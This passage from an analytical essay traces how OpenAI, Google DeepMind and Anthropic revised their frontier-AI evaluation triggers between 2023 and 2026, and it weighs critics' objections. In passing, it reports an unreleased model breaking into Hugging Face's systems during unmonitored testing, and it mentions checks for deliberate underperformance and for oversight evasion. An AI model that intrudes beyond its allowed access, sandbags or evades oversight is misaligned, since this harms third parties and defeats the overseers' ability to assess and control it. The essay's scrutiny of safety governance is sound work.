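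The general rule also does not fully match the examples. Once OpenAI has a Safeguards Report for High capability in cybersecurity, a new model that might reach High but has no plausible chance of reaching Critical seems to fall outside the general rule, because an existing report addresses the risk. But if it is a frontier model intended for release, it matches the first example, and OpenAI must test it. The sensible reading is that the examples set a minimum, because otherwise the duty to test would shrink as OpenAI's models became more dangerous and it accumulated more reports.

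The Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior OpenAI staff, decides whether a model falls under the framework when this is unclear. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments", but not decisions that a model needed no tests.

### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

Version 2 also changed what a full evaluation consists of. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of abilities used as proxies for dangerous ones. For example, the ability to answer questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures can be a proxy for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is the score that would suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold.

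The results go into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is not at the High level and recommend no further action. Otherwise it can find that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" to gather more evidence. Deep dives include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside organisations.

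An indicative threshold is therefore a number set in advance, but crossing it has no fixed consequence. The group weighs the scores against all the other evidence, including doubts about the tests themselves. The framework mentions "periodic" deep dives to check that the automated tests still measure the right things, but does not specify how often. The group decides when to request one, even for a model whose scores suggest that it may be near the Critical level.

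Automation lets a company that releases models often test every release. Anthropic's month-long rounds of testing had strained its teams on a three-month schedule, and OpenAI was updating its models more often than that. Mowshowitz accepted that automated tests were inevitable at this scale, but thought it very unwise to rely on them alone for a model near the borderline. The risk is greatest when the automated test is a poor proxy for the capability it is meant to measure. If a model fails a test of laboratory knowledge because the questions are badly chosen, it will not cross the indicative threshold, and OpenAI need not carry out the deep dive that might have exposed the mistake.

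### More certainty at release, less during training

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in effective compute | Test after any rise of more than 2-fold | No compute condition |
| During training | Tests required, including periodic tests of checkpoints | Tests only if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models justify them |
| Before release | Implied, since only models at "medium" risk or below could go out | Tests for every frontier model planned for external release |
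| After release, model unchanged | Tests as often as needed | No fixed duty to re-test |
| Change in how people can use the model | Not mentioned | New assessment if the old reports no longer apply |
| Doubtful cases | No specific provision | The Safety Advisory Group decides |

Version 2 is the better rule for testing before a release, because OpenAI must now test a frontier model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Under the earlier rule, a model trained with only 1.5 times the effective compute of its predecessor would not have met the 2-fold condition, and OpenAI could have argued that the change was trivial.

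The new rule requires less testing before release. OpenAI will test a model during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage, and OpenAI chooses "an appropriate checkpoint" for the test. The 100-day run described above would therefore have one test or none, instead of three.

This is hard to reconcile with how the framework treats Critical capability. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it plans to release the model. But OpenAI can only find out that an unfinished model has reached that level by testing it, and it doesn't have to test unless it has already forecast the danger. If its forecast is too low, OpenAI would therefore skip the test and not know that it must halt development.

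Version 2 also leaves a gap after release, because an unchanged model is not a "new or updated deployment". Better prompting and agent software can still make that model more capable in practice, which is partly why Anthropic had a six-month condition. OpenAI promises only to watch for new elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations as needed.

The "plausible chance" standard is circular in a way that compute rules were supposed to avoid, because OpenAI must judge a model's ability before it knows whether it has to measure that ability. The first example solves this problem for frontier models headed for release, since they are tested automatically. The problem remains for internal agents, updates and models still in training.

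The bar may be low in practice, since "plausible" is weaker than "likely". But OpenAI gives no figure for "plausible", and the chance of crossing a threshold grows with each update. Suppose the company considers a 2% chance too small to count as plausible, and releases 20 updates that each carry that chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one update crosses the threshold is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

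One remedy is to presume that every model might be dangerous. OpenAI did this for cybersecurity in December 2025, when it wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level. Recent scores justified this approach. On capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a computer system to find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. At the historical pace given earlier, effective compute rises between 1.9-fold and 2.4-fold in three months, depending on whether post-training counts. The old doubling rule therefore might not have required a test between those two models, whereas the presumption would have. But the presumption covered only cybersecurity, and OpenAI can drop it without amending the framework.

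### OpenAI's reasons and the change log

OpenAI's case for the revision rests on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The framework explains that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training" as earlier methods needed, so OpenAI can release better models more often. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, adds that improvements sometimes come without any major new training run. Evaluations therefore had to work at a faster pace. (How well compute tracks the ability of reasoning models is a later question.)

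If this is right, a compute rule by itself would miss important gains, but OpenAI could still have kept the doubling rule as one condition among several, as Anthropic kept its 4-fold figure beside the six-month one. The beta already had a second condition, a major algorithmic breakthrough, which reasoning models would surely have met. Automated tests also weaken the practical case for removing the rule, because they make an extra round of testing during training much easier to run than it was in 2023.

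OpenAI never made an argument against the doubling rule in the framework, and never mentioned there that it was dropping it. The change log in Appendix A has twelve items. They cover:

- the relationship between capabilities, risks and safeguards
- the definitions of High and Critical, and the removal of the two lower levels
- the criteria for choosing which capabilities to track
- the new list of tracked capabilities
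- a second list of capabilities that need more research
- elicitation, and the distinction between scalable evaluations and deep dives
- safeguard guidelines for each risk
- the two kinds of report
- better ways to judge whether safeguards work
- less emphasis on safety drills
- what OpenAI may do if a competitor releases a dangerous model
- the governance process

The item on elicitation comes closest to the subject, but it concerns how OpenAI tests a model, not when. OpenAI introduces the list as "key changes", so it does not claim to be complete. But the list includes the company's retreat from safety drills, which makes it harder to argue that it was only for additions. Readers would have had to compare the two versions to learn that the doubled-compute figure was gone.

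Mowshowitz warned readers that Appendix A was incomplete and that they shouldn't rely on it as a change log. But neither he nor Zach Stein-Perlman, who also reviewed the new version closely, mentioned the doubling rule.

### The critics

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Stein-Perlman approved of the framework's wide new testing scope, which includes agents that only OpenAI's staff use. He objected to what OpenAI would infer from the results.

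OpenAI acknowledges that a single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on a model's ability, since users may later find ways to draw out more. Stein-Perlman replied that the purpose of the tests is to establish an upper bound. A developer can do this by adding a safety buffer for better elicitation, but OpenAI mentioned none. He also found that version 2 hardly mentioned forecasting, which the beta had handled better. This matters because forecasts now determine whether OpenAI tests a model during development.

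He also disputed the value of doing all the testing just before release. In his account, OpenAI had previously rushed evaluations to avoid delaying a launch. If a company is not going to delay, he argued, it would do better to test earlier and keep a buffer. This is a serious problem for version 2, whose main improvement over the beta is the guarantee of tests before release, because those tests may be worth little if the launch date determines how long they last.

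Both critics doubted that the framework would bind OpenAI. Stein-Perlman thought the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk was too vague to be much of a commitment, and he expected the company to do whatever its leadership wanted. In the beta, OpenAI had promised that independent third parties would audit the evaluations, but version 2 provides for outside evaluation only where OpenAI thinks it is warranted. Stein-Perlman called the new provision weaker but more honest, because he believed OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

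Mowshowitz called version 2 a "trust us" document. He pointed out that the leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group and rewrite the framework, though he credited OpenAI with being open about this. In an academic analysis, Sam Coggins and colleagues examined what the text requires of OpenAI and what it only allows, and similarly concluded that the framework does not guarantee any specific mitigation.

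The text supports them on this point. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". But a committee of the board can review decisions, the board can reverse them, and any employee can report a suspected violation. Mowshowitz doubted the board's power, noting that the chief executive, Sam Altman, soon returned after an earlier board dismissed him.

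Much of this was also true of the beta, which gave the leadership the last word too. But the new wording makes a violation harder to prove. Under the beta, if OpenAI had ignored a doubling of effective compute, an employee with access to the figures could have shown that the company had broken its rule. Now an employee who thinks a model had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold can show only that they disagree with the Safety Advisory Group.

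### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, the day before version 2 appeared. The company published no system card for it, saying that it was not a frontier model.

The beta was still in force on that day, and its trigger made no exception for models behind the frontier. OpenAI had to evaluate GPT-4.1 if it represented a non-trivial change in capability or more than a doubling of effective compute. The classification matters much more under version 2, which automatically requires tests for a frontier model but requires them for any other model only if it fits another example or has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. A model derived from one already tested is ordinarily exempt from further measures.

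OpenAI's position is reasonable if GPT-4.1 was weaker, in every area the framework tracks, than a model OpenAI had already tested. In that case it could hardly have posed a new danger. But a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger in one area, such as finding flaws in software, and the way to find out is to run the tests.

OpenAI may well have evaluated GPT-4.1, since the absence of a system card does not show that the company skipped the evaluation. But the case shows that much depends on the word "frontier", which the framework illustrates with o1 and o3 but never defines. In its announcement of version 2, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", and listed six earlier releases for which it had done so. One was o3-mini, a small model, so OpenAI had evidently not reserved the practice for its largest and most capable models. Readers could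 not tell from the list why o3-mini qualified and GPT-4.1 did not.

### Astra and the promised rewrite

OpenAI was still using Version 2 in September 2026, though it had announced that it would change the framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, a separate document about legal compliance, uses compute thresholds, but OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

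The pressure to revise came from models OpenAI had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had tested an upcoming model, Astra, and could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

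The episode counts in favour of version 2, because OpenAI tested a model before release and slowed its own work in response to the result. But the outcome doesn't show whether the forecasting clause required those tests or OpenAI chose to run them. In 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

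In another incident that summer, an unreleased OpenAI model, not Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Although this was a failure of monitoring rather than of the evaluation trigger, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, so a low estimate of the model's ability led to less scrutiny. The circularity in the rule for testing during development comes from relying on the same kind of estimate.

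OpenAI then made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it would also develop the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment". On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to put this into practice. Such a rule would bring back a compulsory check during training that does not depend on a worrying forecast, although OpenAI would again have to decide which runs count as frontier.

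## Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026: from a 6x interval to a two-part test of material change

Google DeepMind removed the compute figure from its evaluation trigger on 4 February 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI did the same. It has since rewritten the trigger twice. Under the current rule, from April 2026, an updated model needs a new full evaluation only if it has improved materially and the company believes the improvement could undermine its earlier case that the risks are acceptable.

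### The aim of May 2024

Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published on 17 May 2024, that it was "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Each test, which it called an early warning evaluation, was meant to measure a dangerous ability and alert the company before the model reached the capability threshold, which Google DeepMind calls a critical capability level.

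The company estimated in a footnote that a 6-fold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. The upper figure follows if a developer enlarges the model and its training data in the same proportion, because compute then grows with the square of the model's size, and the square root of 6 is about 2.45. In practice, better algorithms account for part of the rise, so the model need not grow as much.

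The main text describes the safety buffer only as "adequate", but another footnote gives its size. Google DeepMind would design tests that it was confident would raise the alarm while a model was still at least a 6-fold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, below the threshold. Because the buffer was only as large as the interval between tests, a model might almost reach the threshold before the alarm was raised. Gains from pretraining and fine-tuning could also add up, as they could under Anthropic's two conditions. Using Anthropic's informal estimate of what fine-tuning adds, a model could be nearly 8-fold ahead of the last one tested in effective compute.

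In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the interval was an "aim" and not a commitment. Other writers missed the distinction. In *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (2024), Albergotti wrote on the news site Semafor that the company's models "will be reevaluated" at every six-fold increase. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz described the interval as a minimum.

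Stein-Perlman had read the text correctly. Anthropic could report that it had finished one round of tests three days late because it had promised to finish by a certain date. Google DeepMind had only stated an aim, so a late test would not have broken a rule. The company could fairly reply that it was describing a pilot, which it hoped to have working by early 2025.

The three-month condition was also unclear. Albergotti took it to mean three months of fine-tuning a particular model. It could equally mean three months of progress in fine-tuning methods, which would make an old model due for a test even if the company had not changed it.

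### February 2025: the figures disappear

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) omits both figures. Instead, the company wrote that it intended to evaluate its most powerful frontier models "regularly", and also to evaluate any of these models that could show "an exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models".

Stein-Perlman had criticised Anthropic for promising to check its models "routinely" without saying how often. But Anthropic at least checked them against two numbers, whereas Google DeepMind's only schedule was now "regularly". The clause about exceptional increases did little to help, because a series of models could become far more capable through ordinary improvements without any one of them counting as exceptional.

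The new version added that Google DeepMind would assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training "where appropriate", and might test more often if rapid progress made its safety buffer inadequate. It also introduced the term "alert threshold" for the level at which an early warning evaluation triggers an alert. But it dropped the footnote that gave the buffer's size, so outsiders had no figure they could use to judge whether the buffer was adequate.

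The company did not explain the removal. In other footnotes to version 2.0, it explained why it dropped autonomy as a separate area of risk and replaced its graded levels of deployment safeguards. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), does not include the testing schedule among its three key updates, which are recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for safeguards at release, and an approach to models that deliberately undermine human control.

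The timing strengthened the objection about the word "aiming". Google DeepMind withdrew the intervals in early 2025, which was when it had planned to put the first framework into practice. It had already used the framework when evaluating Gemini 2.0, so the intervals may have had some effect. But they lasted 8.6 months, and on the historical trend a 6-fold rise from pretraining takes 8.7 months. A company following that trend would not have reached the compute trigger, although it would have reached the three-month mark twice.

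*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which announced the first version, described a plan to run the tests "frequently enough" to have notice before a model reached a threshold. Version 2.0 kept that goal but no longer specified how often the tests had to be run to meet it.

### September 2025: a material change is enough

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) again specified when models would be tested. The company would conduct a risk assessment for the first external deployment of every new frontier model. It would do the same for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", until it retired the model or deployed a more capable one.

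This was firmer than anything in the earlier versions, because "we conduct" replaced "we intend" and a new model needed testing even if its effective compute had risen less than 6-fold. The weak point was that the company did not define "material". To find out whether a change was material, it would run general evaluations of coding, reasoning, multilingual and other abilities, for example at the end of a pretraining or post-training run.

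Google DeepMind sensibly reasoned that a material change in a model's abilities may mean that its risks have changed, or that the argument for accepting them no longer holds. The company could only find out which by reassessing the model, so it would do this after every material change.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the new version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They correctly wrote that the update went into more detail about risk assessment, but they did not mention that the rule for repeating an assessment had changed.

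### April 2026: a second condition

Seven months later, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the reason for the rule became part of the rule. A later version of a model now needs a full evaluation before external deployment if two conditions hold:

1. It has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
2. The company believes that the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

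Under version 3.0, a material improvement was enough to require a full evaluation, because it might have undermined the justification. Under version 3.1, the company must also believe that the improvement might have done so. Every update that meets the new test would also have met the old one, but not vice versa, so for these updates the change can only reduce the number of full evaluations.

How much the second condition narrows the trigger depends on how the company reads "could". If a faint possibility counts, nearly every material improvement will meet the condition. But the glossary's example is demanding. It describes an improved version that reaches a capability threshold the previous version had not reached, and a full evaluation is supposed to find out whether that has happened. The glossary also builds the second condition into its definition of a "material capability increase",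 so readers who take the phrase in its ordinary sense will think the trigger is broader than it is.

In other respects version 3.1 is stricter. The company must now evaluate a new frontier model "prior to" its first external deployment, whereas version 3.0 used only the word "for". The duty to re-test no longer lapses when the company releases a more capable model. Version 3.1 also adds two tracked capability levels, which mark significant but less than severe dangers. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other a model's ability to evade oversight. An update that brings a model close to one of these lower levels may therefore require a new evaluation.

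Google DeepMind did not draw attention to the second condition. The closest of the six entries in its change log is "Included more detail on our risk management process". Rijo (2026) went through the log for a trade publication in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* and classed that entry as editorial. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the clearer account of when the company reassesses new versions, but did not mention that a material improvement was no longer enough on its own.

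### How the company decides

Google DeepMind first asks whether a release is a new model or a new version of an old one, because only a new frontier model automatically needs a full evaluation. It treats two releases as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A company that spends most of its effort on post-training could therefore produce a long series of improved versions without any of them counting as a new model.

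For each later version, the company conducts what it calls a material capability change assessment, usually when a post-training run finishes. It compares that version with the last fully evaluated checkpoint, so small improvements add up until the next full evaluation, as they did under Anthropic's 2024 rule.

The assessment draws on four kinds of information:

- **Provenance**: where the model comes from, such as the training run that produced it.
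- **Size**: the nearest thing left to a compute measure, though without a number attached.
- **Modality**: the kinds of material it can take in or produce, such as text, images and sound.
- **General benchmarks**: its scores on tests of broad ability, not specifically dangerous ability.

Google DeepMind does not say how it weighs these or how large a gain counts as material. If a model doubled its score on one benchmark but did not improve on five others, careful people could disagree about whether the change was material.

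For the second condition, the company "may" run light-weight versions of its early warning evaluations, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model remains below the relevant capability levels. These tests are the best feature of the procedure because they measure dangerous abilities directly. They partly avoid the circular problem of having to guess whether a model is dangerous in order to decide whether to test it for danger. But they are optional, and their stated purpose is to confirm that the model is below the capability level itself, whereas an early warning is meant to catch a model while it is still some way short of that level.

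The rule applies to versions the company releases externally. No equivalent trigger exists for models used only by Google's staff, although Google DeepMind recognises in the framework that such use can be dangerous, for instance when a model automates AI research. A high-risk internal deployment needs approval if the model has reached one of the levels for AI research or evading oversight, but the only fixed occasion for checking whether it has is an external release. OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly covers some internal agents. Google DeepMind says it conducts its process "as appropriate" throughout development, and it may judge AI research abilities from the company's own rate of progress.

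### Alert thresholds that can move

An alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full evaluation. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run that evaluation within a 6-fold rise in compute or three months. Now it runs the evaluation when it finds that both conditions of the material-change test hold, which may happen in six weeks or never. Without a defined interval, nobody can calculate how far below the critical level the alert threshold should be. In its glossary, Google DeepMind describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels.

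The alert thresholds may be based on test scores, expert opinion or other information, and the company can change them. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. If they judge that the risks are acceptable and the model is still distant from that level, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold". Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, the response in that situation might have been to adopt additional ways of assessing capability.

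Moving the threshold can be justified. If a harmless model crosses it, most of that model's successors will too, and the threshold will not help the company identify which of them are dangerous. Anthropic's first policy also allowed the company to write new tests if a warning had come too early, but required it to pause training and amend the policy first. Google DeepMind does not commit to pausing, or to publishing the old and new thresholds. The people who move the threshold have also just seen the score that crossed it, and they can always find a reason why the test was too easy.

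Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026), reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached several alert thresholds that Gemini 3 Pro had already reached, but no new ones. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, which is based on Google's model card, reported that one of these was in cybersecurity, though the model remained below the critical level.

### A worked example

Suppose Google DeepMind fully evaluates a new model in January and releases it. The model completes 3 of 12 simulated cyberattacks, below the alert threshold of 8. Eight weeks later, the company finishes another post-training run on the same base model. The updated version scores 85% on a hard mathematics benchmark, up from 60%, and 70% on a programming benchmark, up from 58%.

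The update meets the first condition because the gains are clearly material. To decide on the second, staff review their justification for considering the January model acceptable. It couldn't carry out a long attack without getting lost, which had nothing to do with its mathematical ability. They run a light-weight test of four simulated attacks, and the updated version completes one, about what they would have expected in January. They conclude that the improvement could not materially undermine the justification, and the company releases the update without a full evaluation.

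They may well be right, but four attacks are weak evidence. If the updated version could complete two attacks in three, which is the alert level, and the attempts were independent, the chance that it would complete at most one of four would be (1/3)⁴ + 4 × (2/3) × (1/3)³, or about 11%. If its true success rate were one in two, twice the January rate, the chance would be about 31%. A full evaluation would use more attacks and more varied evidence, and the company tries to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power in such evaluations.

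| | New frontier model | Later version | The update in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 (May 2024) | No separate rule | An aim: every 6-fold rise or 3 months of tuning | Not yet due, but due about a month later |
| Version 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly", or after an exceptional increase | Same | Depends on both words |
| Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Full evaluation for first external release | After any material change | Full evaluation |
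| Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Full evaluation before first external release, except low-risk ones | After a material change that could undermine the case for acceptable risk | No full evaluation |

The original rule would not have called for tests immediately after this update either, because the company had done no new pretraining and effective compute in the 2024 sense had hardly changed. But if the company releases a similar update every eight weeks for a year, the 2024 schedule calls for about four rounds of tests on time alone. Version 3.1 calls for a round whenever the accumulated change meets both conditions, which might happen after the second update or not at all that year.

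The second condition can also depend on what competitors do. Once a model has reached a capability level for misuse, Google DeepMind may consider the abilities of other publicly available models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind could argue that an improved Gemini adds little danger and that the existing justification still holds, whereas a fixed trigger would have required the test anyway.

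### What outsiders can see

An outsider following the example would see the new benchmark scores and perhaps a paragraph on frontier safety in the model card, the short document that accompanies a release. They would not see the assessment of material change, the result of the four simulated attacks, or the reasoning about the January model. Google DeepMind does not promise to publish any of this. The disclosures it describes are mainly about models that have reached a critical level and pose an unmitigated risk to public safety. It "aims" to inform governments about those models.

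Google DeepMind publishes more than the framework requires. Its *Frontier Safety* page says that full results appear in safety reports and summaries in model cards. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, from November 2025, gives the results of a full assessment under version 3.0. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, published a month later, says the company could rely on those results for Flash because Flash was less capable than Pro and Pro had not reached any critical level.

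The argument is sound as long as Flash is weaker in every dangerous area, not just on average. Google DeepMind also gives readers more information than OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, because it says which evaluation it relied on and why. The cards for two 2026 releases also refer to evaluations of earlier models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers to that of Gemini 3.7 Flash. Both cards call the release part of the "Gemini 3 series", but a series name does not show whether two models came from the same foundational training run, which determines whether the automatic rule applies.

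In early 2026, an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a specialised reasoning mode, came close to the worked example. Mowshowitz reported that it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Google DeepMind at first published no safety results for the update. Version 3.0 was in force, so a material increase in performance was enough to require a further assessment. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested the system, relied on an earlier evaluation, or decided that the change was not material.

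The exemption for low-risk releases is even harder to observe. A footnote to version 3.1 lets Google DeepMind skip the full evaluation before, for example, a release to a small number of trusted testers. The responsible body inside the company must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a capability level. This is a better standard than the second condition because it doesn't rely on a guess about the model's abilities. The company does not say how many testers count as a small number, or state that a later public release would need the evaluation. Read literally, the release to testers would already have been the "first external deployment", but the sensible reading is that the exemption postpones the evaluation.

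Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group on 30 September 2026, withholding it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. The report covers each area of risk, with testing by outside organisations and checks on whether the model had deliberately underperformed, so the company clearly did not use the restricted release as a reason to avoid a full evaluation. But an outsider cannot tell from the order of publication whether the company completed the evaluation before the first users had access or used the exemption in the meantime.

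Outsiders also cannot tell who makes these decisions at Google DeepMind. The company refers to "the appropriate governance function", whereas Anthropic names a Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group. The GovAI review of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticised the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, and concluded that it relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

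Google DeepMind acknowledges in versions 3.0 and 3.1 that the science of risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". This caveat appears beside the rules for accepting risk, a decision the company will normally make with the results of a full evaluation. It has less evidence when it decides whether an updated model needs that evaluation, and that decision depends on what it believes.

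## Anthropic, 2026: the 4x number disappears

After OpenAI dropped its doubling rule in April 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the three companies with a compute figure in its evaluation trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed both the 4-fold rise in effective compute and the six months of accumulated tuning gains, along with the preliminary assessment that checked for them. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an extra analysis whenever it releases a model that it finds "significantly more capable" than those it has already covered.

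The company has since revised the policy four times without bringing the figure back. The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated 8 July, contains the phrase "effective compute" only in its change log, in the entry describing the 2024 rule. A related phrase, "effective scaleup", appears in a footnote on what doubling the pace of AI progress would mean. If a normal year brings 3-fold more compute and 3-fold better algorithms, a combined 9-fold gain, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. The footnote explains the capability threshold for automated research and does not affect when Anthropic tests its models.

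Anthropic did not announce the removal. In the change log, it calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a post about the reasons for it. That post mentions neither the compute figure nor the testing interval. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also dropped their figures without announcing it.

### From a duty to test to a duty to publish

A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public. For each one, the company must present its evaluations and their results, describe the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Under version 3.0, the report must also cover unreleased models that Anthropic's staff use if the company determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

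Two events require a separate analysis between reports, which Anthropic now calls an off-cycle update. One is the public release of a significantly more capable model. The other is a finding that an unreleased model poses significant extra risk. Anthropic has 30 days from the date of that finding to publish, regardless of when staff began using the model.

The old trigger required Anthropic to run a full evaluation, while the new one requires it to publish an analysis. Anthropic still needs test results to present at least every six months, because a Risk Report must include evaluations of the models it covers. But it may analyse similar models together, and the clause on off-cycle updates doesn't require new tests. Anthropic must publish its analysis of a new model when it releases the model, but the regular reports aren't tied to releases.

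The remaining number, three to six months, is better in one respect than the number it replaced. It sets the kind of deadline that Zach Stein-Perlman had found missing from the 2024 policy, and anyone can check the dates to see whether Anthropic has met it.

Anthropic tied the earlier phrase "notably more capable" to two numbers, but it does not define the new phrase, "significantly more capable". The change also lets Anthropic avoid an off-cycle analysis by finding that an improvement is not significant. Under the 2024 rule, the Responsible Scaling Officer could add evaluations but not waive them.

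| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement that counts | 4-fold rise in effective compute | "Significantly more capable" than the models in the latest Risk Report | "Significantly more capable" than all models whose risks Anthropic has analysed publicly |
| Time | Six months of accumulated tuning and elicitation gains | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Same, but the report may describe the position up to 30 days earlier |
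| What Anthropic must then do | Run a full evaluation | Publish a discussion of the model | Publish an analysis of the model's risks |
| Unreleased models | Same test as for released models | Discussion within 30 days of a finding of significant extra risk | Same, but only for risks from misalignment and automated research |

### How version 3.3 reworded the off-cycle rule

The first two revisions did not change the timing. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified the threshold for automated research, and version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.3 followed on 26 May and, according to Anthropic's update log, "refines our approach to off-cycle updates".

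The main refinement changed which models Anthropic compares a new release with. In version 3.0, it used the models in the most recent Risk Report. It now uses all models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or "other public artifact".

Suppose "significantly" meant a doubling of effective compute, and the latest Risk Report covers a model at 100 units. Anthropic then releases a model at 250 units, with a system card that analyses its risks. Later it releases another at 400. Both releases need a discussion under version 3.0, because both are more than double 100, but only the first needs one under version 3.3, because 400 is only 1.6 times 250.

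This is a reasonable way to save work. Improvements still add up from the last model analysed, so a series of small steps cannot go unexamined indefinitely, and the next Risk Report has to cover the second model anyway. The weakness is that a system card can count as an analysis, although the policy lists required contents only for Risk Reports. A few thin paragraphs in a system card might be enough to make that model the baseline for the next one. The policy also joins the risks with "or": chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, "or automated R&D". Read literally, this allows a model that Anthropic has analysed only for biological risk to serve as the baseline for a new model whose main danger is automated research, though Anthropic probably does not intend that.

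The rule for unreleased models became narrower. In version 3.0, it covered all the risks for which Anthropic has capability thresholds, including weapons. It now covers only misalignment and automated research, apparently because Anthropic assumes its own staff won't use a model to build a weapon. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't cover someone who steals the model.

Version 3.4 then allowed a Risk Report to describe the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said it wanted the reports to be thorough and to stay useful for several months, which would be easier if authors did not have to add last-minute developments. It had given a similar reason in 2024 for lengthening its three-month testing interval.

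Together, the two periods can keep a model out of Risk Reports until about seven months after its release. This happens if Anthropic releases the model the day after one report's coverage date and publishes the next report six months after the last. At the historical rates given earlier, effective compute rises about 4-fold in seven months, or 8-fold with post-training. The reporting schedule alone is therefore no stricter than the old compute trigger, and anything faster depends on how Anthropic interprets "significantly".

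### Thresholds that were hard to judge

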